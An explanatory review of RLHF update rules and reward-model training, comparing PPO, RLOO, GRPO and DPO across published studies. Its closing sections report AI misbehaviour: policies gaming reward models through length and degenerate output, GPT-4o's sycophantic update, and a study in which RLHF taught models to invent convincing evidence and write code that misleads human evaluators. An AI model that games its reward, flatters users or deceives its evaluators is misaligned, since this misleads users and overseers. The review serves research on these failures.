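The weighting worked without flattening in a small artificial task, where each action was a point on a plane and the reward model had only four hidden units. Under ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell. With the unflattened weights, the policy came close to the best possible one in three rounds. The principle is therefore sound, but it may explain little of the language-model results.

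A simpler way to emphasise relevant comparisons is to discard the rest. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, started with about 75,000 old human comparisons and trained reward models on the 2,000 closest in style to the policy's answers. They tried four versions of the filter with a small GPT-2 policy and used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The resulting policies won 54%, 50%, 53% and 56% of the time against a policy whose reward model had learned from 2,000 random comparisons. A second round raised this to between 53% and 59%, but by then the reward models trained on filtered data had seen twice as much data as the baseline's.

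The results against a reward model trained on 75,000 random comparisons were erratic. After two rounds, two versions won 55% of the time. The other two, including the one that had done best against the smaller baseline, won 41%. Choosing relevant comparisons probably helps a little, and it avoids the huge weights of an exact correction.

### Training on the reward model's own scores

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose SAVE, which treats the reward model's own scores as labels. The reward model gets a second output, a value head, which predicts from the prompt alone the average score V of the policy's answers. At each step, the policy writes 16 answers. Those that score above V count as good and those below V count as bad. With one answer on each side, the loss is

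−log σ(r⁺ − V) − log σ(V − r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the good and the bad answer. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with an imaginary average answer as the opponent. The value head then trains towards the actual average, and the updated reward model rescores the answers before the policy learns from them. At the start of a run, SAVE ignores answers within 1.1 points of V. This margin shrinks to zero by the halfway point. If all the remaining answers lie on one side of V, the reward loss skips the prompt.

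Wang and colleagues started from a public 3-billion-parameter reward model, used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy, and measured the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% |
| Further training on existing preference pairs | 76.4% |
| Highest-scoring answer against lowest-scoring answer | 76.1% |
| SAVE with the group's exact mean in place of V | 68.6% |
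| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

The gain of 1.3 points is uneven across benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.3% on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to stylistic bias, and from 69.2% to 71.4% on JudgeBench, which tests judgments of difficult answers. On PPE Preference, which tests agreement with human preferences, it rose from 68.4% to 68.6%, and with a smaller policy it fell to 67.5%. This is roughly what one would expect from the objection, since a model that trains on its own scores might become more consistent but cannot learn more about what people like.

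The improved reward model trained better policies. On Arena-Hard, reinforcement learning with it raised a fresh 4-billion-parameter policy's score from 31.9% to 33.9%, while training with the original reward model lowered it to 30.2%. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 50.0% to 54.2% with the improved reward model and to 51.7% with the original. Language models judged all the responses. SAVE took 29 hours, compared with 26 for ordinary GRPO, and needed 62 gigabytes of memory instead of 50.

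One example from the paper helps explain why the exact mean did so badly. When asked for the topic of a passage, the policy generated "Color cinematography" (scored 7.469) and "Color motion-picture photography" (7.719). Both are right, so training the highest-scoring answer against the lowest would teach the reward model to prefer one wording for no reason. The value head had predicted 5.375, so SAVE counts both as good.

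The paper presents these two scores as the highest and lowest in their group, so every other answer must also have scored above 5.375, and SAVE would have skipped the prompt. A prediction more than 2 points too low prevented a spurious lesson. An exact mean always falls between the highest and lowest scores, so it splits even a group of equally good answers.

SAVE fails on the example of the rare bad answer. If the policy gives that answer 69% of the time, the average score is about 3.4. The bad answer scores 1.6 points above the average and the good answers score 3.4 points below it, so they all differ from the average by more than even the initial margin. Training then raises the bad answer's score and lowers the others. SAVE mostly widens existing gaps between the scores of the answers it trains on, so a better ranking has to come from how the reward model generalises to other answers.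 Wang and colleagues prove that policy training supplies informative samples for this process, but their proof assumes that SAVE's loss rises where the reward model's true errors grow, and in this example the loss is small although the error is large.

### Showing the reward model the policy's hidden states

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the vectors the policy's last layer produces for each token of an answer. An added attention module combines these vectors with the reward model's own summary of the answer before the scoring layer computes the final score. The hidden states get little weight at first and more as training goes on. Only the attention module and the scoring layer are trained, so updating them at every step takes little compute.

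The labels again come from the reward model's scores, with the highest-scoring answer in each group treated as better than the lowest-scoring one. An extra loss term widens the gaps between scores, because late in training the reward model often scores all the answers in a group nearly the same.

R2M's results are stronger than SAVE's. With RLOO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy from 75.3% to 81.6%. Retraining only the scoring layer with self-generated labels, without hidden states, gave 31.0% on AlpacaEval and just 66.9% on summaries. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval result to 25.4%, so the states do help.

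According to the paper, they contribute new information. The reward model's initial accuracy on the test set of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, was 72.3%. Attaching the untrained module lowered it to 68.3% or 69.2%, depending on the policy, and training raised it to 77.4% or 78.6%. This is the best evidence against a strict form of the objection, since the labels came from a reward model less accurate than the one trained on them.

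A hidden state is a function of the prompt, the answer and the policy's weights. The reward model already takes the prompt and the answer as input, and the weights come from pretraining, fine-tuning and the reward model's own scores. Hidden states may represent the text in a form that makes quality easier to detect, much as a second pretrained model would in an ensemble. That would make better use of existing knowledge but add no new evidence about what people prefer. UltraFeedback's preference labels come from an AI judge rather than from people.

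Part of the gain may be unrelated to accuracy. When the researchers dropped the self-generated labels and kept only the term that widens the gaps, the AlpacaEval win rate was still 31.5%, which preserved about half of the total improvement over RLOO. Larger gaps mean larger updates in RLOO, so the policy may have learned faster, as in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. R2M's labels would be wrong on the rare bad answer, as SAVE's are, because that answer has the highest score in its group.

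### Correct labels from a checker

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) takes its reward model's labels from outside the loop. It trains small models on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model whose inputs are the question, the reference answer and the policy's attempt. The reward model classified 89.4% of attempts correctly on a benchmark for such models, but when it was kept fixed, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy still learned to exploit it. Near step 120, the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52% while the reward rose close to its maximum of 1. The paper reports that average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from about 55% to 38.9% by the end of training, although the five scores it lists average 29.2%.

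Cooper updates the reward model at every step. It picks one of the policy's answers that a rule-based checker accepts, and an assistant model rewrites this answer to reach a wrong result. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewritten version. Hong and colleagues use the checker only to find right answers because its acceptances are reliable. In their test, 96% of the answers it accepted were right, but it recognised only 63% of all right answers, since many had an unexpected format.

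With these updates, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy reached an average accuracy of 58.0%. The reward model's benchmark accuracy stayed around 89.7%. The updates seem to have removed errors that were too rare to show up in the benchmark but common enough in the policy's answers to ruin the run.

Cooper shows that regular updates can prevent a collapse when the labels are correct. This is consistent with the objection, because the checker and the reference answers supply the information that the policy's samples lack. A developer who has both can also use the checker directly as the reward, which gave 57.5% in the same experiment, only half a point less than Cooper. Open-ended requests have no reference answer to check against, and Hong and colleagues list this dependence on verification tools as a limitation.

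The wrong answers in Cooper's pairs come from the assistant model, so the reward model is never trained on the policy's own exploits marked as wrong. A problem yields no pair if none of the policy's answers passes the checker, so the updates have to begin while the policy still solves some of the problems.

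## Direct comparisons with PPO, and what developers use

A better reward model would help every update rule, so researchers usually compare PPO with simpler methods by training a policy with each method on the same reward model, then comparing the finished policies. In the best-known comparison, Ahmadian and colleagues ran ablations of PPO and then full training runs, in which RLOO did much better than PPO.

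### RLOO against PPO

They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, to hold conversations. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, on conversations only. They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts with answers from the datasets. The fourth row is PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Summaries (Pythia) | Conversations (Pythia) | Conversations (Llama) | Length of Llama's answers |
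|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 tokens |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 tokens |
| REINFORCE, running average | 1 | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 tokens |
| Simplified PPO | 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 tokens |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 tokens |
| DPO | – | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 tokens |

RLOO with four samples had win rates 10, 15 and 32 points higher than PPO's. For conversations, GPT-4 could also answer "neither", so a win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean a policy lost more often than it won. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. For example, on Pythia conversations, RLOO did 4 points better with two samples than with four, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 prompts.

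On summaries, most of RLOO's lead came from sampling several answers per prompt. Simplifying PPO added 2.8 points, and moving to REINFORCE with a running average added 0.3. A second sample then added 3.5 points, and going from two samples to four added 3.7.

The runs had the same number of steps, so RLOO with four samples per prompt also learned from about four times as many answers as PPO. REINFORCE, which used one answer per prompt like PPO, beat PPO by only 3 points on summaries, but by 9 and 23 points on conversations.

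### Was the PPO baseline well tuned?

On Llama conversations, where the gap was largest, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, about a quarter as long as RLOO's. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO policy replied only that this can cause muscle soreness or injury. RLOO's answer began with the same sentence, then explained the cause and advised stretching gradually. GPT-4 was instructed to choose the more helpful response.

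Ranking the seven Llama runs that used the reward model, including two with RAFT, by answer length gives the same order as ranking them by win rate, except that the top two are swapped. DPO's answers were much longer still but did no better, so extra length seems to have helped only up to about 60 tokens.

GPT-4 may have been right to mark down the one-sentence answers as less helpful. But the longer answers also scored higher on the reward model that PPO was supposed to be maximising, so a policy that stops after one sentence has optimised badly, and the paper doesn't explain why. An implementation detail could be responsible, since Huang and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards alone shortened PPO's summaries.

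Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, then used the same rate for every method. They also kept the standard version of PPO as the main baseline in their table, although their ablations had shown that λ = 1 worked better. RLOO's lead on Llama conversations is 32 points over the standard version and 12 points over the simplified version.

Other results on the same summarisation task suggest that well-run PPO can catch up. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from Huang and colleagues' best PPO run with a Pythia model of the same size to human summaries in nearly 80% of comparisons. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) took the SFT and reward models from that project and trained with RLOO instead, using two samples per prompt. GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries 78.7% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the judges differ,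 but Hugging Face itself calls RLOO's win rate competitive with PPO's rather than better.

Longer training is one likely reason for the stronger PPO result. Huang and colleagues sampled a million answers, whereas the PPO run in the earlier comparison sampled at most about 307,000.

### A benchmark with equal tuning

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tried to avoid unequal tuning. They compared about seventeen methods in more than 3,500 training runs, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a reward model of the same size. For each method, they tested all 27 combinations of three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of one setting specific to that method. They chose the settings after consulting the methods' designers.

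A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then judged the best run of each method against the SFT model on 200 prompts. "Actor-critic" here means a method with a value model but without PPO's clip.

| Method | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Training on the best of n | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
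| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 56% | 59% |

The abstract lists IPO and best-of-n training among the methods that did consistently well, but on conversations IPO barely beat the SFT model and best-of-n training did no better than PPO. GRPO, online DPO and both forms of REINFORCE beat PPO on both tasks. The benchmark did not include RLOO.

PPO and actor-critic had nearly equal results, so clipping probably isn't what limited PPO's performance. The value model is a more likely cause, which agrees with the ablations of λ.

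The methods got equal numbers of trials but were not tuned equally well. The researchers varied one setting specific to PPO, the sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's choices are. They tried 1, 1.5 and 2. A token that is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is only 10 times as likely at a temperature of 2, yet PPO's best summarisation runs used 2. They did not vary λ, the clip or the number of gradient steps per batch. For GRPO, they varied the group size, trying 10, 20 and 50 answers per prompt.

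With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO on summaries is too large to be chance, but chance could explain the differences among the leading methods.

Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge is right about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, even a policy whose answers were always better would score only about 70%, but GRPO scored 75%. Perhaps these pairs were easier to judge than those used to measure accuracy, or perhaps the judge, a Gemma model like the reward model, shared some of its preferences. If it did, the win rates would partly measure how well each method had exploited the reward model.

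Some policies exploited the reward model. The researchers report that mode collapse, in which a policy gives nearly the same output every time, sometimes produced artificially high rewards. One bad summary they show is just the fragment "increa" repeated. They also warn that results from 2-billion-parameter models may not carry over to larger ones.

### Tuned PPO against DPO

PPO's defenders have mostly compared it with DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the conversation dataset Ahmadian and colleagues had used. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. Against iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new answers and ranks them with a reward model, PPO won 36% to 28%.

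This result makes the earlier PPO baseline look weak. Ahmadian and colleagues had found almost the reverse with a similar model. In their tests, PPO won 32.0% of comparisons against the dataset's answers and DPO won 61.9%.

Xu and colleagues identified three changes that improved PPO: normalising the advantages, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy. The table shows results as these changes are added one at a time. The conversation results are average scores from a separate reward model not used in training. The programming results are the share of introductory problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved at least once in five attempts.

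| Version | Conversation score | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

In programming, where the rewards came from test cases, a badly configured PPO run solved fewer than half as many problems as the SFT model it started from, and a well-configured one solved more. But with a learned reward model, the basic version already achieved most of the gain, so these three settings probably don't explain why PPO did so badly on conversations in the earlier study.

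On a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, Llama 2 models trained with PPO and with iterative DPO both gave safe answers more than 99% of the time. But the PPO model was more helpful, scoring 1.69 points above a published comparison model, while the iterative DPO model scored 2.96 points below it.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* covers more datasets and finds a smaller advantage for PPO. It compares 13-billion-parameter models trained with each method on each of five preference datasets, using 11 benchmarks. The PPO models scored 0.7 points higher on average and were ahead on all five datasets. They did better in coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse in truthfulness (2.5). The safety gain comes entirely from one dataset of votes by Chatbot Arena users, on which DPO made the model much less safe. On the other four, the two methods differed by less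 than a point.

The choice of preference data mattered more. Across 14 datasets, the average scores of DPO models ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters increased the gain from best-of-n sampling from 5.8 points to 10.3, but raised the PPO policy's average score by only 0.6 points.

### Why beating DPO doesn't settle the question

Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO trains on fresh samples, uses a separate reward model and measures the KL penalty on the policy's own answers. RLOO and GRPO also train on fresh samples scored by a reward model, and normally keep some form of KL penalty. PPO differs from them only in its value model and how it uses it, and neither comparison with DPO tested the effect of that difference separately.

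Xu and colleagues' theoretical argument has the same limitation. They prove that any policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies minimise the DPO loss without being optimal for any such reward model, as in Song and colleagues' example. The proof concerns the optimum of the standard RLHF objective, not how training reaches it, so it supports RLOO, which has the same objective, as much as PPO.

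Huang and colleagues found another possible reason why PPO beats DPO. A DPO policy is also an implicit reward model, with the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model as its score. They trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons in the same order, at three model sizes and with four random seeds. At every size, the implicit scores predicted human choices less accurately than the ordinary reward models did. Any method that uses a separately trained reward model, not only PPO, benefits from this greater accuracy.

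Iterative DPO is closer to PPO because it also trains on the policy's own answers. But Xu and colleagues' version worked in rounds, so many of its samples came from older versions of the policy. In Spangher and colleagues' benchmark, fully online DPO beat PPO on both tasks.

### Comparisons on larger models

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared PPO and GRPO on a 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 model. Both methods used the same reward model, trained on preference pairs and on answers labelled right or wrong. Both sampled four answers per prompt and normalised the scores within each group of four, so PPO had GRPO's group baseline as well as its own value model.

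| | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| PPO | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| GRPO | 51.5 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 86.1 | 70.3 | 52.0 |

The average difference between PPO and GRPO is 0.3 points. PPO scored higher on programming (LiveCodeBench), while GRPO scored higher on science questions (GPQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). These benchmarks have known answers, so no judge could favour a particular style or length, but the scores are little evidence of how well people would like the policies' replies to open-ended requests.

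Hou and colleagues found training less stable without a value model. They steadied it by shrinking all negative rewards by a constant factor, so bad answers changed the policy less. They took eight gradient steps on each batch, and taking fewer might also have steadied training.

They also found that PPO benefits from sampling several answers per prompt. Going from one answer to four generally brought the largest improvements. Using sixteen brought little further improvement on most benchmarks and clearly lowered the score on AlignBench, a test of general preferences in Chinese. They recommend four or eight. RLOO's advantage over PPO may therefore be smaller when PPO samples four answers per prompt instead of one.

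Nvidia has compared update rules on much larger models. *HelpSteer2* (2024) starts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and applies PPO, DPO and a third method, SteerLM. DPO did especially well on Arena-Hard and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), published a few months later, compares DPO, PPO and REINFORCE starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. PPO and REINFORCE used the same reward model, and PPO's value model started every round as a copy of that reward model.

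In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Nvidia's researchers used only RLOO because earlier work had found it substantially better than PPO and DPO with similar reward models and data. That finding is the best evidence for RLOO over PPO at 70 billion parameters, though it comes from one developer's implementation of both.

The paper then keeps the update rule fixed and changes the reward model. Each run also uses the prompts from its reward model's training data.

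| Policy | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 62.4 | 8.29 |
| RLOO, multilingual reward model | 69.8 | 8.81 |
| RLOO, earlier Nvidia reward model | 80.7 | 9.04 |
| RLOO, new English reward model | 87.0 | 9.24 |

Using a different reward model and prompts changed the Arena-Hard score by up to 17 points, so even a modest difference between two reward models could hide a difference between PPO and RLOO or be mistaken for one.

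### What the methods cost

The table compares what each method needs, with numbers of answers typical of the experiments described above.

| Method | Models in use | Models being trained | New answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| RLOO | 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| GRPO | 3 | 1 | 4 to 50 |
| Online DPO | 3 | 1 | 2 or more |
| Offline DPO | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In Hugging Face's tests, RLOO used 50% to 70% less memory than PPO. It ran about twice as fast with a 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. By the earlier estimate, the value model takes up about 44% of the memory PPO needs, so removing it could account for most of this saving. Removing a small value model, like the one OpenAI used with its largest policy, saves much less memory.

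Sampling several answers per prompt doesn't have to take more computation. A developer can use 128 prompts with four answers each instead of 512 prompts with one answer each, and the policy still generates 512 answers per batch, though the batch covers fewer prompts. If the developer keeps all 512 prompts, as Ahmadian and colleagues appear to have done, generation takes four times as much computation, which can cancel out the time saved by dropping the value model.

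Hugging Face also found that the mismatch between the probabilities computed in generation and in training, which is larger at the reduced precision common in training, affected RLOO more than PPO. The library's version of RLOO kept PPO's clip but applied it to the whole answer, so small mismatches added up. The clip cancelled the update for about 3% of the data with PPO and for 20% to 40% with RLOO.

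The post's example exaggerates the effect by comparing the total log-probability of ten tokens with that of nine, which gives one answer a ratio of 12.2. Over the same nine tokens, the ratio is about 0.98. The measured share of canceled updates is still plausible. If each token's ratio has an independent error of about 5%, a 53-token summary has an error of about 37%, and the clip would cancel roughly 30% of updates. RLOO matched PPO's win rate despite losing this much data. Basic REINFORCE avoids the problem because it uses no ratio.

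### What developers use

In their published work, developers have moved away from PPO to several different methods. Meta used best-of-n training and then PPO for Llama 2. Hou and colleagues point out that Meta describes only DPO for Llama 3. Nvidia tested several methods in 2024 and used RLOO in 2025. DeepSeek introduced GRPO for mathematics.

Researchers who develop new update rules have also begun comparing them with methods other than PPO. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLOO, with two answers per prompt, as the baseline in its experiments with learned reward models. If this becomes standard, new papers will show how methods compare with RLOO but will reveal little about PPO.

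Developers now use verifiable rewards for some tasks, but these have not replaced learned reward models. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeepSeek R1 use both verifiable rewards and preference data. Hou and colleagues trained a single reward model on comparisons for open-ended requests and right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and code. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses learned reward models even for coding, and its best policy raised the coding score on WildBench, a set of real user requests, from 51.7 to 62.0.

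A developer's success with GRPO on mathematics is weak evidence that it will work well with a learned reward model, because GRPO's scaling can magnify meaningless differences in the reward model's scores.

Much less is known about closed models. Xu and colleagues describe ChatGPT and Claude as products of PPO, but their reference for Claude is the chat service's web address. Hugging Face states that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with PPO but cites no source. In 2024, Hou and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model. Reports that a laboratory used PPO can't show which update rule works best, because the laboratory may never have tested RLOO with the same care.

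Meta released the weights of Llama 3 70B Instruct, but *HelpSteer2* calls the model's training recipe undisclosed. Spangher and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, withheld details of their hardware.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would start every method from the same SFT model and use the same reward model. A separate judge would score several checkpoints from each run, so that the choice of when to stop did not depend on that reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues compared the checkpoints with the highest reward on test prompts, which could favour over-optimised policies.

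A fair comparison should also give every method the same amount of computation, or at least the same number of generated answers, and let PPO generate several answers per prompt. Tuning is harder to equalise, because PPO has more settings that matter. If every method gets 27 trials, PPO is the most likely to miss its best configuration. The result is fair for a developer who can run only 27 trials, but it doesn't show what PPO can do at its best. Reporting each method's best result after 5, 25 and 100 trials would show how it performs with both limited and extensive tuning.

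Because the same β can lead to different KL divergences, researchers could train each method with several values of β and plot win rate against divergence. They should also compare answers of similar length, or adjust the win rates for length as AlpacaEval does. Otherwise the judge compares a 16-token answer with a 60-token one, and the result may depend mostly on its preference for detail.

The judge should come from a different model family than the reward model, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. The comparison also needs far more prompts than most studies have used. With 200 separate prompts per method, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two win rates near 50% only if the true gap is at least about 14 points. Detecting a 3-point gap with the same probability takes about 4,400 prompts per method. If the judge makes random errors on 30% of pairs,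 the measured gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.2, and the study needs about 27,000 prompts per method. Using the same prompts for both methods would reduce the number needed, but the study would still need repeated training runs, because the random seed alone can change a PPO policy's win rate by more than 3 points.

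## Failures seen in trained models: length, flattery and lost variety

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a policy's answers, but not what the policy changed to win. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues suggest why some changes recur. When a reward model compresses many criteria into one score, easily detected surface traits such as length and a deferential tone still strongly influence that score. Producing these traits is easier than reasoning better, so training pushes the policy towards them.

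### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: human judgments of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated preferences between chat replies (RLCD). To find the gain at equal length, they grouped the answers of the SFT model and the PPO policy by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the two models' average rewards within each bin.

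They also replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, any answer of 117 tokens gets 0.75, whatever it says. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges compared each policy with the SFT model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
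| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from the two models had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%. On Stack, the SFT answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO could gain less by making them longer.

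The length-only policies did about as well as those trained on thousands of comparisons. A bias towards long answers among the judges can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to add detail to write more. When they removed the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

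They tried several repairs to PPO, including tripling the KL coefficient, dropping long answers from the batch and adding a length correction to the reward:

R′ = R + (1 − length/N) · σ

Here N is the longest desirable answer and σ is a running standard deviation of the rewards. If N is 200, a 100-token answer's reward rises by half a standard deviation and a 300-token answer's falls by half. With this correction, the reward did not rise during training on WebGPT or Stack. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred the corrected policy to ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. Even when training succeeded, none of the fixes brought answers back to the SFT model's length.

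Balancing the reward model's WebGPT training data by length lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13. But accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, so imbalance in the data can't be the whole cause of the correlation. Data augmentation worked better, lowering the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets with no loss of accuracy.

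Singhal and colleagues conclude that the reward model is the main source of the length bias. RLOO or online DPO would maximise that model's scores too, and GRPO adds a length bias of its own by averaging over tokens.

Researchers can also correct the evaluation, though this doesn't change the policy's outputs. AlpacaEval computes a length-adjusted win rate by modeling the log-odds of winning as a sum of terms, then setting the term for the difference in length to zero. Suppose a policy wins 65% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.62. If the length term accounts for 0.40, the remaining 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of 55%. The correction treats the whole effect of length as bias, so an answer also loses credit when it is longer because it includes a necessary warning.

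### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, and that the signals' relative weights shape the models' behaviour.

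The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI doesn't disclose the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 1 point higher on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply's total is 0.2 higher, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply's total is 0.1 higher. Changing only the weights can therefore make training push the policy toward flattery.

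OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same feedback the update had rewarded, so a good result was to be expected. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and launched the update.

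As a stopgap, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to test for sycophancy, to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to consider an early trial phase for volunteers. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That might discourage empty praise, but long-term satisfaction still measures how much users like the model. A different update rule would not have helped if flattering answers had the highest combined reward.

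### A habit traced to one reward signal

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the source of a stranger habit, ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin". After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and the increase was even larger with GPT-5.4. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

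OpenAI took answers generated during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers that mentioned these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some of the policy's answers ended up in later SFT data, so new models learned the habit by imitation.

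OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI instructed it in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning goblins. Restarting each run from the SFT model, which helped in the simulation by Wolf's team, can't remove a habit that the SFT data already contain.

### Wrong answers that people accept

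A false argument may look exactly like a good one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether PPO makes false arguments more convincing. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. Both tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could compare human approval with correctness. They recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

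| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before PPO | Wrong answers accepted after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but, even when wrong, could pass the three to five tests a judge typically wrote. The students spent slightly longer on its programs than on the original model's. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, PPO made the models more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the rewards caused the problem,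 rather than PPO.

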